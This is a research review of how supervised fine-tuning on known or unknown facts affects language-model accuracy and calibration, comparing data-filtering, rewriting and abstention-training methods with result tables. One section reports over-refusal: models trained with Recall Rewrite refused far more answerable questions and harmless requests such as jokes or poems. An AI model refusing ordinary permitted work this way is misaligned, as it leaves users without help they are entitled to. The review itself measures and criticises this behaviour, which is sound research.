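*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) looks for a similar drift in tasks where the model writes out its answer. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on English–Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. They tracked each test output across passes through the training data.

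Confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the output's tokens, rose in 51% to 68% of these changes, depending on the model and task. It often rose without any improvement in the output. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reading comprehension, confidence rose in about 53% of all cases, but quality also improved in only 8% of all cases. In the other 45%, confidence rose without an improvement in quality, but some of these answers stayed equally good, so not all of them show growing overconfidence.

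Comparing the first pass with the end of training is more informative, because it shows how often confidence and quality moved in opposite directions. For Llama on reading comprehension, 51% of outputs became worse while the model became more confident, and 12% became better while it became less confident. This overconfidence was more common than the reverse in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The clearest exception was Flan-T5 on translation, where 80% of outputs improved while their probability fell.

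Scores based on agreement among samples instead showed underconfidence more often than overconfidence in 14 of the 18 combinations, but usually only slightly more often. To calculate these scores, the researchers generated several versions of each output while randomly switching off parts of the network, then measured how much the wording differed. The score rises as the versions diverge, so a higher score means lower confidence. The researchers do not state whether they reversed it. If they did not, the results actually lean towards overconfidence.

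Their headline result has a similar problem. Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, they report that calibration worsened in 112 cases and improved in 104. Some of the scores rise with confidence and others fall with it, so the same change in a model can count as both an improvement and a worsening. For BART on reading comprehension, calibration improved by 0.626 when measured with token probability and worsened by 0.638 when measured with token entropy, although both reflect much the same change in the model. The near-even split is therefore weak evidence of how often SFT harms calibration. The calibration measure is also closer to AUROC than to ECE, because it assesses how well confidence ranks outputs by quality.

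The study does support the observation that token probabilities can rise without any gain in quality. But the researchers did not sort the training examples into known and unknown, so the study can't show that familiar data was responsible. They suggest that probability also reflects how closely an output resembles the training data, and they found small associations between the two for some models and tasks.

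### Training on unknown facts can also harm calibration

An experiment with invented facts complicates the claim that unknown data helps. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B facts about 200 fictional authors. They then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

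The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Ordinary SFT raised the score by 14.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. A schedule that reduced the learning rate whenever the loss was high limited the increase to 9.1 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as with ordinary SFT.

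The Brier score also depends on accuracy, which fell by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA. If the model had stated 80% confidence throughout, that fall alone would have added 0.139 × (0.64 − 0.04), or about 8 points, to the score. But staying at 80% confidence while accuracy falls is also a calibration failure. The model had lost some of its knowledge, and its stated confidence had not fallen enough to match.

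This result shows that training only on unknown facts does not guarantee good calibration. It does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because Prashant and colleagues did not train a comparison model on known facts, and such a model might have been better or worse calibrated.

### Can both findings be right?

Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts made a model answer fewer questions correctly, while Wang and colleagues found that training on unknown examples left it better calibrated. Their experiments differ in several ways:

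| | Gekhman and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
| Questions | Short answers in free text | Mostly multiple choice |
| Main measure | Accuracy | ECE |
| "Known" examples | Three SliCK categories | HighlyKnown only |
| Length of training | 50 passes, or about 307,000 examples counting repeats | About 1,200 examples by step 600, if each step used one batch of two |

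The results don't logically contradict each other, because they use different measures. Suppose one model gets 85 of 100 questions right with 96% average confidence, and another gets 78 right with 80% confidence. The first makes fewer false claims (15 compared with 22), but its confidence is 11 points too high, while the second's is 2 points too high. Filtering out unknown facts could produce the first model, and training on them could produce the second.

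This doesn't explain why the accuracy results also differ. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown examples reduced accuracy in long training, but Wang and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they removed known ones. The question format may explain the difference. Correcting a mistaken choice among four options may teach the model something about the subject or the task, whereas memorising an obscure birthplace teaches it little that helps it answer questions about other people.

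Kang and colleagues' account of blind guessing also implies that multiple-choice examples the model doesn't know can help calibration, as long as the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. But a model with a low ECE on option probabilities can still state false answers without hedging in free text.

The starting model probably matters too. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction-tuned models were visibly more overconfident on MMLU than the pretrained models they came from. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same kind of gap with and without the chat format, so the prompt format does not explain it. Wang and colleagues therefore probably started with models that were already overconfident. Unknown examples may have corrected some of that overconfidence, and a well-calibrated base model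 would have less to correct.

Work on preference-trained models offers some support for this. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such models on questions from the relevant subject, which reduced their ECE from between 14 and 20 points to between 2 and 7. The training greatly reduced confidence in wrong answers and slightly raised it in right ones. They did not separate known from unknown questions, so the improvement can't be credited to either. They also warn that training such a model too far for accuracy makes it overconfident again.

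However, existing overconfidence can't be the full explanation, because confidence kept rising during training on known examples. Some later works, including *BaseCal* (2026), treat overlap with pre-training data as a possible cause. *BaseCal* also lists biased reward models, preference training that favours one response too strongly, and forgetting.

Training length could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Early in training, unknown examples contradict the model's guesses and keep its confidence down. Once the model has memorised them, they no longer have this effect, and learning them may have disrupted facts it used to know. Zucchet and colleagues saw a small model become overconfident about unfamiliar people as it began to memorise individuals. The model in the experiment with fictional authors had also learned most of its new facts by the time its calibration was measured. If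 this explanation is right, unknown examples help calibration until the model learns them. No study has yet followed one model through both stages.

The practical conflict is smaller than it appears, because "known" in the all-known sets meant only HighlyKnown questions. A builder who removes only the Unknown examples keeps the MaybeKnown ones. The model sometimes gets these wrong, so some targets still contradict its choices. Gekhman and colleagues found that the MaybeKnown examples also gave the best accuracy. Keeping only HighlyKnown examples is therefore the hardest kind of filtering to justify.

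### An experiment that would decide

A single experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would take one base model and a large set of short factual questions labelled with SliCK, then build five training sets of equal size, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% Unknown examples. They would fill the rest of each set with examples from the three known categories in their natural proportions. They would train the base model separately on each set for 50 passes, saving it after the first pass, when its accuracy on held-out questions peaks, and after the last pass.

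At each of these points, the model would answer new questions from all four SliCK categories, once in free text and once with four options. The researchers would report the share of false claims and the ECE for each category, and for all categories together in their natural proportions. They would calculate the ECE from both token probabilities and agreement among samples. Separate figures matter because the same ECE can reflect overconfidence or underconfidence. On Unknown questions in free text, accuracy is close to zero, so the ECE nearly equals the average confidence. On HighlyKnown questions, accuracy is usually close to 100%, so a high ECE would more often mean that the model is underconfident.

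If training on known examples raised confidence on Unknown questions but kept false claims rare on HighlyKnown ones, both findings would be right, and builders would face a trade-off. If the sets with many Unknown examples gave better calibration after one pass but worse after 50, training length would explain the conflict, and early stopping would matter more than the mixture. If those sets improved calibration only on questions with four options, that would be no reason to keep unknown facts in free-text training data. Repeating the experiment with an instruction-tuned version of the same model would show how much of the benefit comes from repairing existing overconfidence.

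## Removing or rewriting what the model does not know

Once a builder has probed the data, the coarsest option is to drop every example that depends on facts the model does not know. The builder can also replace the target with an answer the base model wrote, cut the unfamiliar claims from it, or rewrite it around the claims the model can recall.

An invented example shows how these options differ. The training question is "Who was Clara Whitfield?", and the target answer is "Clara Whitfield was a British civil engineer. She was born in Leeds in 1874, designed the Harrow Bridge and won the Telford Medal." The base model knows that she was a British civil engineer and that she designed the bridge, but not where or when she was born, or that she won a medal.

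### Dropping whole examples

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, ranked training questions by how well known their subjects were. They measured this by the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page for short questions, and by the base model's loss on the answer for history questions from MMLU. They then trained on the best-known half, the least-known half, a random half or the full set. If few people read Whitfield's page, training on the best-known half would discard the whole example, including the facts the model knows.

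Training Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on the best-known half of the data gave accuracy 4 to 7 points higher than training on the least-known half, and equal to or slightly higher than training on the full set. On the history questions, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the best-known half, 58.8% after the full set and 55.6% after the least-known half. However, training on a random half gave only slightly lower accuracy than training on the best-known half. A training set therefore seems to need some well-known examples, but removing all the others adds little. Gekhman and colleagues' filtering test on short questions supports the same conclusion.

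In a more tightly controlled test, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets, one about famous subjects and one about obscure ones, using only questions with the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor". On new questions with different answers, the model trained on famous subjects scored 44.5%, and the model trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. The gap was widest on questions about obscure subjects, so training on obscure examples did not prepare the model for obscure questions.

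Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer that has a single layer. Asked for Edwin Wallock's occupation, the model can draw on his name or on the word "occupation", which by itself suggests common jobs such as "actor". Each training step changes the attention paid to names in proportion to

s_rel − p_rel

Here s_rel is the name's score for the right answer minus its average score across all answers, where each answer is weighted by the model's current probability for it. p_rel is the same quantity for the question's wording.

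Suppose p_rel is 3. For a famous actor with an s_rel of 5, the difference is +2 and attention to the name rises. For an obscure actor with an s_rel of 1, the difference is −2 and attention falls. The change affects every question with the same wording, so training on obscure actors also reduces attention to names the model knows. Llama 7B's attention to names did fall after training on obscure subjects, and Dang and colleagues later found a similar effect with unknown people.

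In a simulation, less common facts did harm even though the model had seen all of them in pre-training and could recall them in their original format.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared this kind of filtering with their own method. Filtering improved accuracy over ordinary SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons on short questions, by at most 3.5 points. On LongFact, a test of long answers, filtering helped two models but lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 64.5 to 63.1. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of sorting long answers as a whole.

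### Replacing targets with the base model's own answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, avoid unknown facts by having the base model write the factual targets:

1. A language model decides whether each instruction calls for facts. Instructions that do not, such as a request for a story, keep their human-written targets.
2. For each factual instruction, the base model sees five similar instructions with their human answers.
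3. It then writes ten answers of its own, which become the targets.

For Whitfield, one of these might be "Clara Whitfield was a British engineer, born in London in 1880, who designed the Harrow Bridge." This leaves out the medal but adds a birthplace and birth year that the model made up, and no step in the procedure removes them.

In a pilot study that supports the basic idea, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on biographies it had written either unaided or with retrieved documents. The biographies written with documents were much more accurate, but training on them gave slightly worse results, with 35.7% of the model's claims correct, compared with 37.9% after training on the unaided biographies.

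They then applied the full procedure to Llama-2 70B, using 3,200 examples from OpenAssistant. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the average share of an answer's claims that a reference source supports. On biographies, the score rose from 44.7% with human targets to 49.5% with FLAME, and the average biography had 1.2 fewer correct claims and 7.3 fewer wrong ones. On another set of factual requests, the score hardly changed (54.4% and 54.2%). On general instructions, a judge model preferred the FLAME model's answers 51.2% of the time, so the model followed instructions about as well as before.

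Huang, Feng and colleagues found that FLAME lowered accuracy on TriviaQA's short questions by 8 to 17 points compared with ordinary SFT. The drop may be large because a wrong guess in a short answer makes the whole target wrong.

### Cutting unfamiliar claims

UNITcut, a method from Wu and colleagues, scores the uncertainty of each claim in the human-written target using claim-conditioned probability, and removes claims above the 75th percentile. A language model then joins the remaining claims into a fluent answer, or writes an apology if none remain.

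For Whitfield, this would probably remove the birthplace and year. It might keep the medal, because "Telford Medal" is easy to predict after "civil engineer" and "won the", even if the model couldn't correctly answer a question about which medal she won.

Wu and colleagues tested UNITcut on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with 16 combinations of model and training data. UNITcut increased the share of true claims in every case. The largest gains came with Llama. When Llama was trained on all of LFRQA, a collection of long answers from seven fields, 70.5% of the claims in its biographies were true with the cuts, compared with 50.2% without them. For Qwen, the figures were 54.4% and 49.6%.

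The drawback was less informative answers. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how informative each model's answers were compared with a baseline model's, regardless of accuracy. Cutting claims lowered Llama's score by 5.6 to 17.5 percentage points. Qwen's score fell in some cases and rose in others.

### Keeping the answer and listing the doubtful claims

Wu and colleagues' second method, UNITref, leaves the original answer intact and adds a note about its uncertain claims. The target answer about Whitfield would end by noting that the model is not sure of her birthplace, Leeds, or her birth year, 1874. If no claims are uncertain, the note expresses confidence in the whole answer. If more than ten are uncertain, it expresses doubt about most of the answer instead of listing them.

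The main answers were about as truthful and informative as after ordinary SFT, so the benefit depends on whether the notes flag the right claims. Wu and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of wrong claims the model flags and the percentage of correct claims it leaves unflagged. A model that flags 30% of its wrong claims and leaves 78% of its correct claims unflagged scores 54%, while random flagging scores 50%.

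The models scored only 50.5% to 55.4%. They scored higher, 57% to 72%, at flagging the claims that the probe rated as uncertain, so they had learned part of what was in the notes. But the probe's uncertainty scores only weakly predict whether a claim is true. Flagging claims directly by those scores, even with the best possible threshold, would have reached only 57% to 66%. The notes therefore give a user little help in deciding which claims to check.

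### Rewriting around what the model can recall

Recall Rewrite, the main method in Becker and colleagues' *Stick to What You Know*, tests each claim by asking the base model separate questions about it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the human target without the claims that fail, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. If the base model gave different answers when asked which medal Whitfield had won, the new target would be "Clara Whitfield was a British civil engineer who designed the Harrow Bridge."

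Most rewrites were light. The median rewritten answer kept 97% of its original length, and more than a third of the answers lost no claims. Another 302 of the 3,467 targets became refusals.

Becker and colleagues also introduce Evidence Rewrite, which adds a fact-check to FLAME. The base model writes an answer and then expands it. A second model checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new target from the claims that pass. For Whitfield, the check would remove London and 1880 from the FLAME answer.

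*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a similar method that also handles mathematics and code. Because each step in such answers depends on the one before, the method cuts the answer at the first error and adds "Unsure from here".

### The methods compared on the same data

Becker and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning Qwen 3 4B with each one, using the same OpenAssistant prompts and training settings. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of the 500 subjects in WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The percentages below are the share of claims in the answers that had support.

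| Training targets | Biographies: supported share | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | WildHalu: supported share | WildHalu: supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 36.0% | 4 | 5,061 | 76.6% | 8,059 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 73.0% | 7,882 |
| UNITcut | 45.1% | 3 | 5,043 | 81.2% | 8,111 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 6 | 3,663 | 80.1% | 7,842 |
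| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 84.2% | 6,157 |

Recall Rewrite produced the highest share of supported claims, but halved the number of supported claims in biographies. The table implies that the standard model made about 9,000 unsupported claims in its biographies, the UNITcut model about 6,100 and the Recall Rewrite model about 2,000. UNITcut therefore removed about 2,900 unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones, while Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000, along with 2,500 supported ones. UNITcut is the better choice for a builder who needs to preserve coverage.

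FLAME did not help, contrary to Lin and colleagues' results. Becker and colleagues point out that the base model's own answers contain false claims, and FLAME then trains the model on them. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since a 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more errors than Llama-2 70B. The better results from Evidence Rewrite suggest that checking the answers matters, although its targets also went through the extra expansion step.

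GPT-5-mini prepared the Recall Rewrite data, while the older GPT-4o-mini prepared the Evidence Rewrite data, so some of the gap between the two may come from the difference in helper models.

Becker and colleagues repeated only standard SFT and Recall Rewrite on OLMo 3 7B. On biographies, replacing standard SFT with Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals rose from 3 to 120 and supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. The final official version of OLMo 3 did better there than Recall Rewrite, with a supported share of 51.8% and 4,860 supported claims. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from 77.9% to 82.7%, higher than any official OLMo 3 version they tested.

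### Why the headline score overstates the gain

On the Qwen biographies, FActScore rose from 34.1% to 76.4%. But Becker and colleagues' version of the score counts each refusal as a fully supported answer, so the Recall Rewrite model's 252 refusals contributed 50.4 points. A model that refused every question would score 100%.

Excluding refusals, the Recall Rewrite model scored about 52% on average and the standard model about 34%, a gain of about 19 points. This comparison is still biased toward Recall Rewrite, because its model refused many of the hardest questions while the standard model tried to answer them.

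For the 248 people both models answered about, 56% of the Recall Rewrite model's claims were supported, compared with 49% for the standard model. The answers themselves therefore improved by about 8 points, and most of the rest of the improvement came from declining to answer.

Most of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals on biographies were justified. The standard model answered 248 of the 252 questions that the Recall Rewrite model refused, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. Only one of the 248 answers was mostly correct. On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model refused 55 questions, including 8 that the standard model had answered mostly correctly. One of those 8 was about the blood thinner Lovenox, and all 21 claims in the standard model's answer were supported.

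### What makes the model refuse

Becker and colleagues then tested whether unknown claims were responsible for the difference. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, changing only the mix of known and unknown claims in the other answers:

| Known share of claims that need stored knowledge | Biographies: supported share | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | WildHalu: supported share |
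|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 | 79.0% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 | 78.7% |
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 | 84.7% |

Going from 0% to 50% known claims barely changed the supported share. The improvement came only when every claim was known, so removing half of the unknown claims may achieve little. The targets' average length also varied, from 12.6 claims in the 0% set to 16.5 in the 100% set, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change in refusals.

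The result fits Kang and colleagues' account of blind guessing. The 0% and 50% sets paired unfamiliar material with both refusals and detailed answers. In the 100% set, refusal was the main response the model could learn for such material.

Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies depended on its refusal examples as well as its more careful probe. When Becker and colleagues kept the usual claim filter but reduced the refusals in the training data to 100, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and its supported share fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's.

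### Refusing questions that have answers

UnknownBench tests whether a model refuses the right questions. It mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no answer, because they rest on a false premise (FalseQA), ask about an invented concept (NEC) or contain a made-up noun (RefuNQ). Becker and colleagues report precision and recall, from which one can calculate how often each model refused the two kinds of question:

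| Test | Unanswerable questions refused, standard SFT | Unanswerable questions refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused, standard SFT | Answerable questions refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| NEC | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled over-refusal on all three tests. Overall accuracy rose by 3.8 points on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ, but fell by 1.8 on FalseQA. Much of the change is that the model refuses more often. It improved only modestly at distinguishing questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

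Recall Rewrite had little effect on general abilities compared with standard SFT. The average score across tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions was 69.8 for standard SFT and 68.9 for Recall Rewrite. Instruction following fell from 57.5% to 54.3% because the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of the refused prompts asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing, which does not depend on factual knowledge.

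Some of the over-refusal may come from the training data, in which GPT-5-mini had replaced the answers to some harmless requests, such as "Tell me a funny joke!", with refusals. In 7 of the 302 refusals, the probe had removed no claims, and in 114 it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge. Builders could prevent some over-refusal by keeping the original answer whenever the probe removes nothing, and by reviewing refusals where it removed only a small share of the claims.

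### Filtering by the model's beliefs or by outside evidence

A training claim can be true but unfamiliar to the model, or false but consistent with what it has learned. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) tested whether truth or familiarity matters more when choosing training data. They compared reference text, mostly from Wikipedia, with text the model had generated, and filtered the claims in two ways.

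The external filter kept claims that a reference document supported. The internal filter kept claims that a classifier predicted to be true from the model's activations, much as in *Inside-Out*. Newman and colleagues trained this classifier on the external filter's labels for a separate set of subjects. They matched the number of claims across these training sets because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors. For a control set, they kept claims at random.

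The table shows the share of correct claims for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Training text | Filter | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no further tuning) | – | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Reference text | None needed | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Reference text | Internal | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model's own text | Random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's own text | External | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
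| Model's own text | Internal | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The model's own text with the internal filter gave the best result here and with both other models tested, though for Llama-2 on plots it beat the external filter by only 0.1 points. This text contained more false claims than the externally filtered data, yet models trained on it were more accurate. Matching what the model believed seems to have mattered more than removing false claims.

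One possible reason is that an external filter keeps lucky guesses. If the model guessed correctly that Whitfield was born in Leeds, the claim would pass, and training on it would reward guessing. An internal filter might reject the claim because the model doesn't actually know it.

The internal filter's advantage may come partly from vagueness. When the filters disagreed, the claims that only the internal filter accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those that only the external filter accepted, and vague claims are easier to get right. All the tuned models also wrote much less. In biographies, the average fell from 63 claims before tuning to about 10 after training with the internal filter. The random control shows that shorter training answers explain much of the improvement over the untuned model, but not the further gains from filtering.

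These results seem to conflict with those of Becker and colleagues, who got better results from filtered human answers than from the model's own text. But they checked the model's own text only against outside evidence, not with their recall test. Using the recall test on that text would be the closest match to the best method in the other study.

### Detail, cost and the need for a stronger model

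*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* lets the builder choose how much detail to give up for accuracy. The base model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge ranks them by their share of correct statements. Building the fine-tuning target from a lower-ranked answer makes the model more cautious but less complete. HALT reports that Llama3-70B's correctness rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine at the most cautious setting, but the model kept only about half of the content it produced after ordinary fine-tuning.

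Recall Rewrite offers a similar choice, since the builder can change how many correct answers it requires for each claim. Requiring fewer keeps more facts but produces more errors. Becker and colleagues found that UNITcut kept more supported claims than the two loosest settings, with a similar or better FActScore. Using the detailed questions is therefore worthwhile only if the builder also wants a strict filter.

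FLAME changes long answers with the least work, since it needs only the base model's samples and a classifier for the instructions. The rewriting methods also need a model to split answers into claims and write the new answers, and Recall Rewrite requires probing every claim as well.

If the helper model is stronger than the base model, its mistakes and habits enter the training data. In one case, Recall Rewrite removed a claim about a programming construct, and GPT-5-mini rewrote working code that did not need to change. In another, it removed a song's title and performer but left the question "Would you like to know more about the song?" GPT-5-mini prepared all three sets in the 0%, 50% and 100% comparison, which is some evidence that the gains do not come only from its writing style.

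The helper can be a small open model. Newman and colleagues split and merged claims with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. HALT, however, used the much larger Llama3-405B as its judge, which still mislabelled an average of 0.27 to 1.14 statements per answer, depending on the subject.

### Factuality measured, calibration mostly not

Ghosal and colleagues measured only accuracy. The results for FLAME, UNITcut, HALT, Recall Rewrite and the internal filter show how many claims were correct, how much the models wrote and, in some cases, how often they refused. UNITref's test comes closest to measuring calibration because it checks whether the model expresses doubt about the claims it gets wrong. But like AUROC, it measures how well doubt separates correct claims from wrong ones, not calibration.

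These methods should improve calibration in words, in a limited sense. If readers take every unhedged statement in a biography as certain, they will be wrong about 64% of the standard Qwen model's claims and 44% of the Recall Rewrite model's, so the second model's wording is less overconfident, though still badly so.

Token probabilities could change in either direction. Wang and colleagues found that training only on facts the model knew very well made it overconfident. Recall Rewrite's probe also lets through some facts that the model recalls unreliably, which may limit the rise in confidence. Tightening the filter to reduce false claims also removes more of these facts.

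## Training the model to express uncertainty on unknown examples

A data builder can also keep the questions that the model cannot answer and change their target answers to express uncertainty. Kang and colleagues found that training on "I don't know" targets for these questions teaches the model to abstain selectively. Gekhman and colleagues found that it also makes the model answer fewer questions correctly.

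"I don't know" is only one possible target. Suppose a training question asks where Clara Whitfield, the invented engineer, was born. The reference answer is Leeds, but the base model gives it in only 5 of 50 attempts and usually answers London. Researchers have tried several kinds of target for such a question:

| Design | Training target |
|---|---|
| Plain abstention | "I don't know" |
| Answer with a statement of doubt | "Leeds", then "I am unsure" |
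| Extra token | "Leeds", with part of the target probability moved to a new token that means "I don't know" |
| Stated number | A low confidence, such as 0.05, after the model's own answer, "London" |

### Replacing the answer or adding doubt to it

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested the first two designs. They asked the base model each training question once and labeled the question "certain" if the answer matched the reference and "uncertain" otherwise. A single attempt is an unreliable test of what the model knows, since a question the model gets right half the time could receive either label.

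One version replaces the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "It is not known." The table shows results for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and on MMLU. All figures are shares of the full test set, calculated from the reported accuracy and answer rate.

| Test questions | Untuned model: correct | Ordinary SFT: correct | Ordinary SFT: wrong | Replaced answers: correct | Replaced answers: wrong |
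|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained domains | 41.5% | 66.5% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% |
| ParaRel, new domains | 34.5% | 41.8% | 58.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% |
| MMLU, trained domains | 41.4% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU, new domains | 47.6% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 15.8% |

Wrong and right answers both fell sharply. One possible reason is that the labels came from the untuned model, so they trained the model to abstain on questions that it initially failed but could have learned to answer. There were many such questions, since ordinary SFT (first row) raised the share of correct answers by 25 points.

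The main version of R-Tuning keeps the reference answer, adds the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and trains the model to reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The tuned model still answers every question, so coverage does not fall. However, the training data still includes unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues found can make a model less accurate on facts it already knows. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, which may limit this risk.

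The R-Tuning paper evaluates this version by average precision, which is high when confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. On new ParaRel domains, LLaMA-13B scored higher with R-Tuning than with ordinary SFT (77.3 vs. 64.1), but LLaMA-7B scored lower (74.6 vs. 78.1).

In another variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and added "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers. With LLaMA-13B, the ECE was between 0.06 and 0.12 on the four tests, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 after ordinary SFT. This is direct evidence of better calibration, but the two models' confidence was measured differently. The variant's confidence came from token probabilities, including that of "sure", while the ordinary model's came from agreement among ten samples.

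### Moving probability to an extra token

IDK-Tuning, a method from Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, adds a token for "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary. Whenever the model's most probable next token is wrong, a share λ of the target probability moves to the new token:

λ = Π × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most probable token))

The correct token keeps the remaining 1 − λ. Π limits how much probability can move to the new token, and Cohen and colleagues set it to 0.5. If the model gives 10% to the correct token, "Leeds", and 40% to "London", λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% "Leeds" and 37.5% the new token. If "Leeds" is already the most probable token, no probability moves, and an added loss of −log(1 − p(new token)) discourages the model from expressing uncertainty unnecessarily.

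The limit and the added loss are meant to keep training stable. Without them, the model learned to put most of its probability on the new token everywhere. Training still broke down for two very small models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new token was so low that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss extremely large.

Cohen and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens of ordinary text with this method, so this was continued pre-training, not SFT. Mistral 7B still answered 52% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while its wrong answers fell from 48% to about 20%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to about 6%, but correct answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%.

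Sampling several answers and abstaining unless more than half of them agree came close to the trained token's results without any training. This method answered 52.5% of questions correctly and about 24% wrongly on TriviaQA, and 20.4% correctly and about 9% wrongly on PopQA. Much of the trained token's advantage is therefore that the model needs to answer only once.

Huang, Feng and colleagues use the same formula during SFT in a method called SEAL, but their model never outputs the extra token. Instead, its probability helps to choose among eight candidate answers that the model develops in parallel. Each candidate's score is

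log p(answer | question) − average of log[1 / (1 − p(extra token))]

where the average runs over the answer's tokens. An answer with a 50% probability for the extra token at every step loses 0.69, while one with 10% loses only 0.11.

With Llama-3-8B, SEAL was more accurate than ordinary SFT, scoring 66.5% against 64.1% on TriviaQA and 39.0% against 32.3% on PopQA. Some of this gain may come from decoding, since SEAL searched over eight candidates while the ordinary model took the most probable token at each step. SEAL also does not show the user which answers are doubtful, so it improves accuracy but not the calibration of the wording.

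Both methods treat every wrongly predicted token as a sign of ignorance, including words that are merely hard to predict. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the loss to factual tokens such as names.

### Stating a number that matches the success rate

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, train a model to state a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response the target

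confidence = 0.5 × q + 0.5 × z

Here q is the share of the 50 responses that are right, and z is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the Whitfield example, q is 0.1, so a response of "Leeds" gets a target of 0.55 and a response of "London" gets 0.05. The average target over the 50 responses is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. The targets therefore match the success rate on average, while right responses get higher targets than wrong ones.

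The model solved many questions either every time or never, so 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1. To train the model on more of the values in between, Wang, Luo and colleagues draw an equal number of responses for each target value. They train it on the confidence value in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct responses, so that it does not learn to repeat its mistakes. Because the model generated the responses itself, this training introduces no unknown facts.

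CalibSFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence. Before any such training, the three models tested stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, and the update to each confidence value is proportional to that value's probability. If a model states 0.2 once in a thousand responses, training will hardly make that value more common, even when it would earn a higher reward.

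The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight of general questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that 1 or 0. ECE is in percentage points.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
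|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 0.72 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 14.2 | 0.80 | 25.5 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 14.5 | 0.82 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 8.6 | 0.86 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

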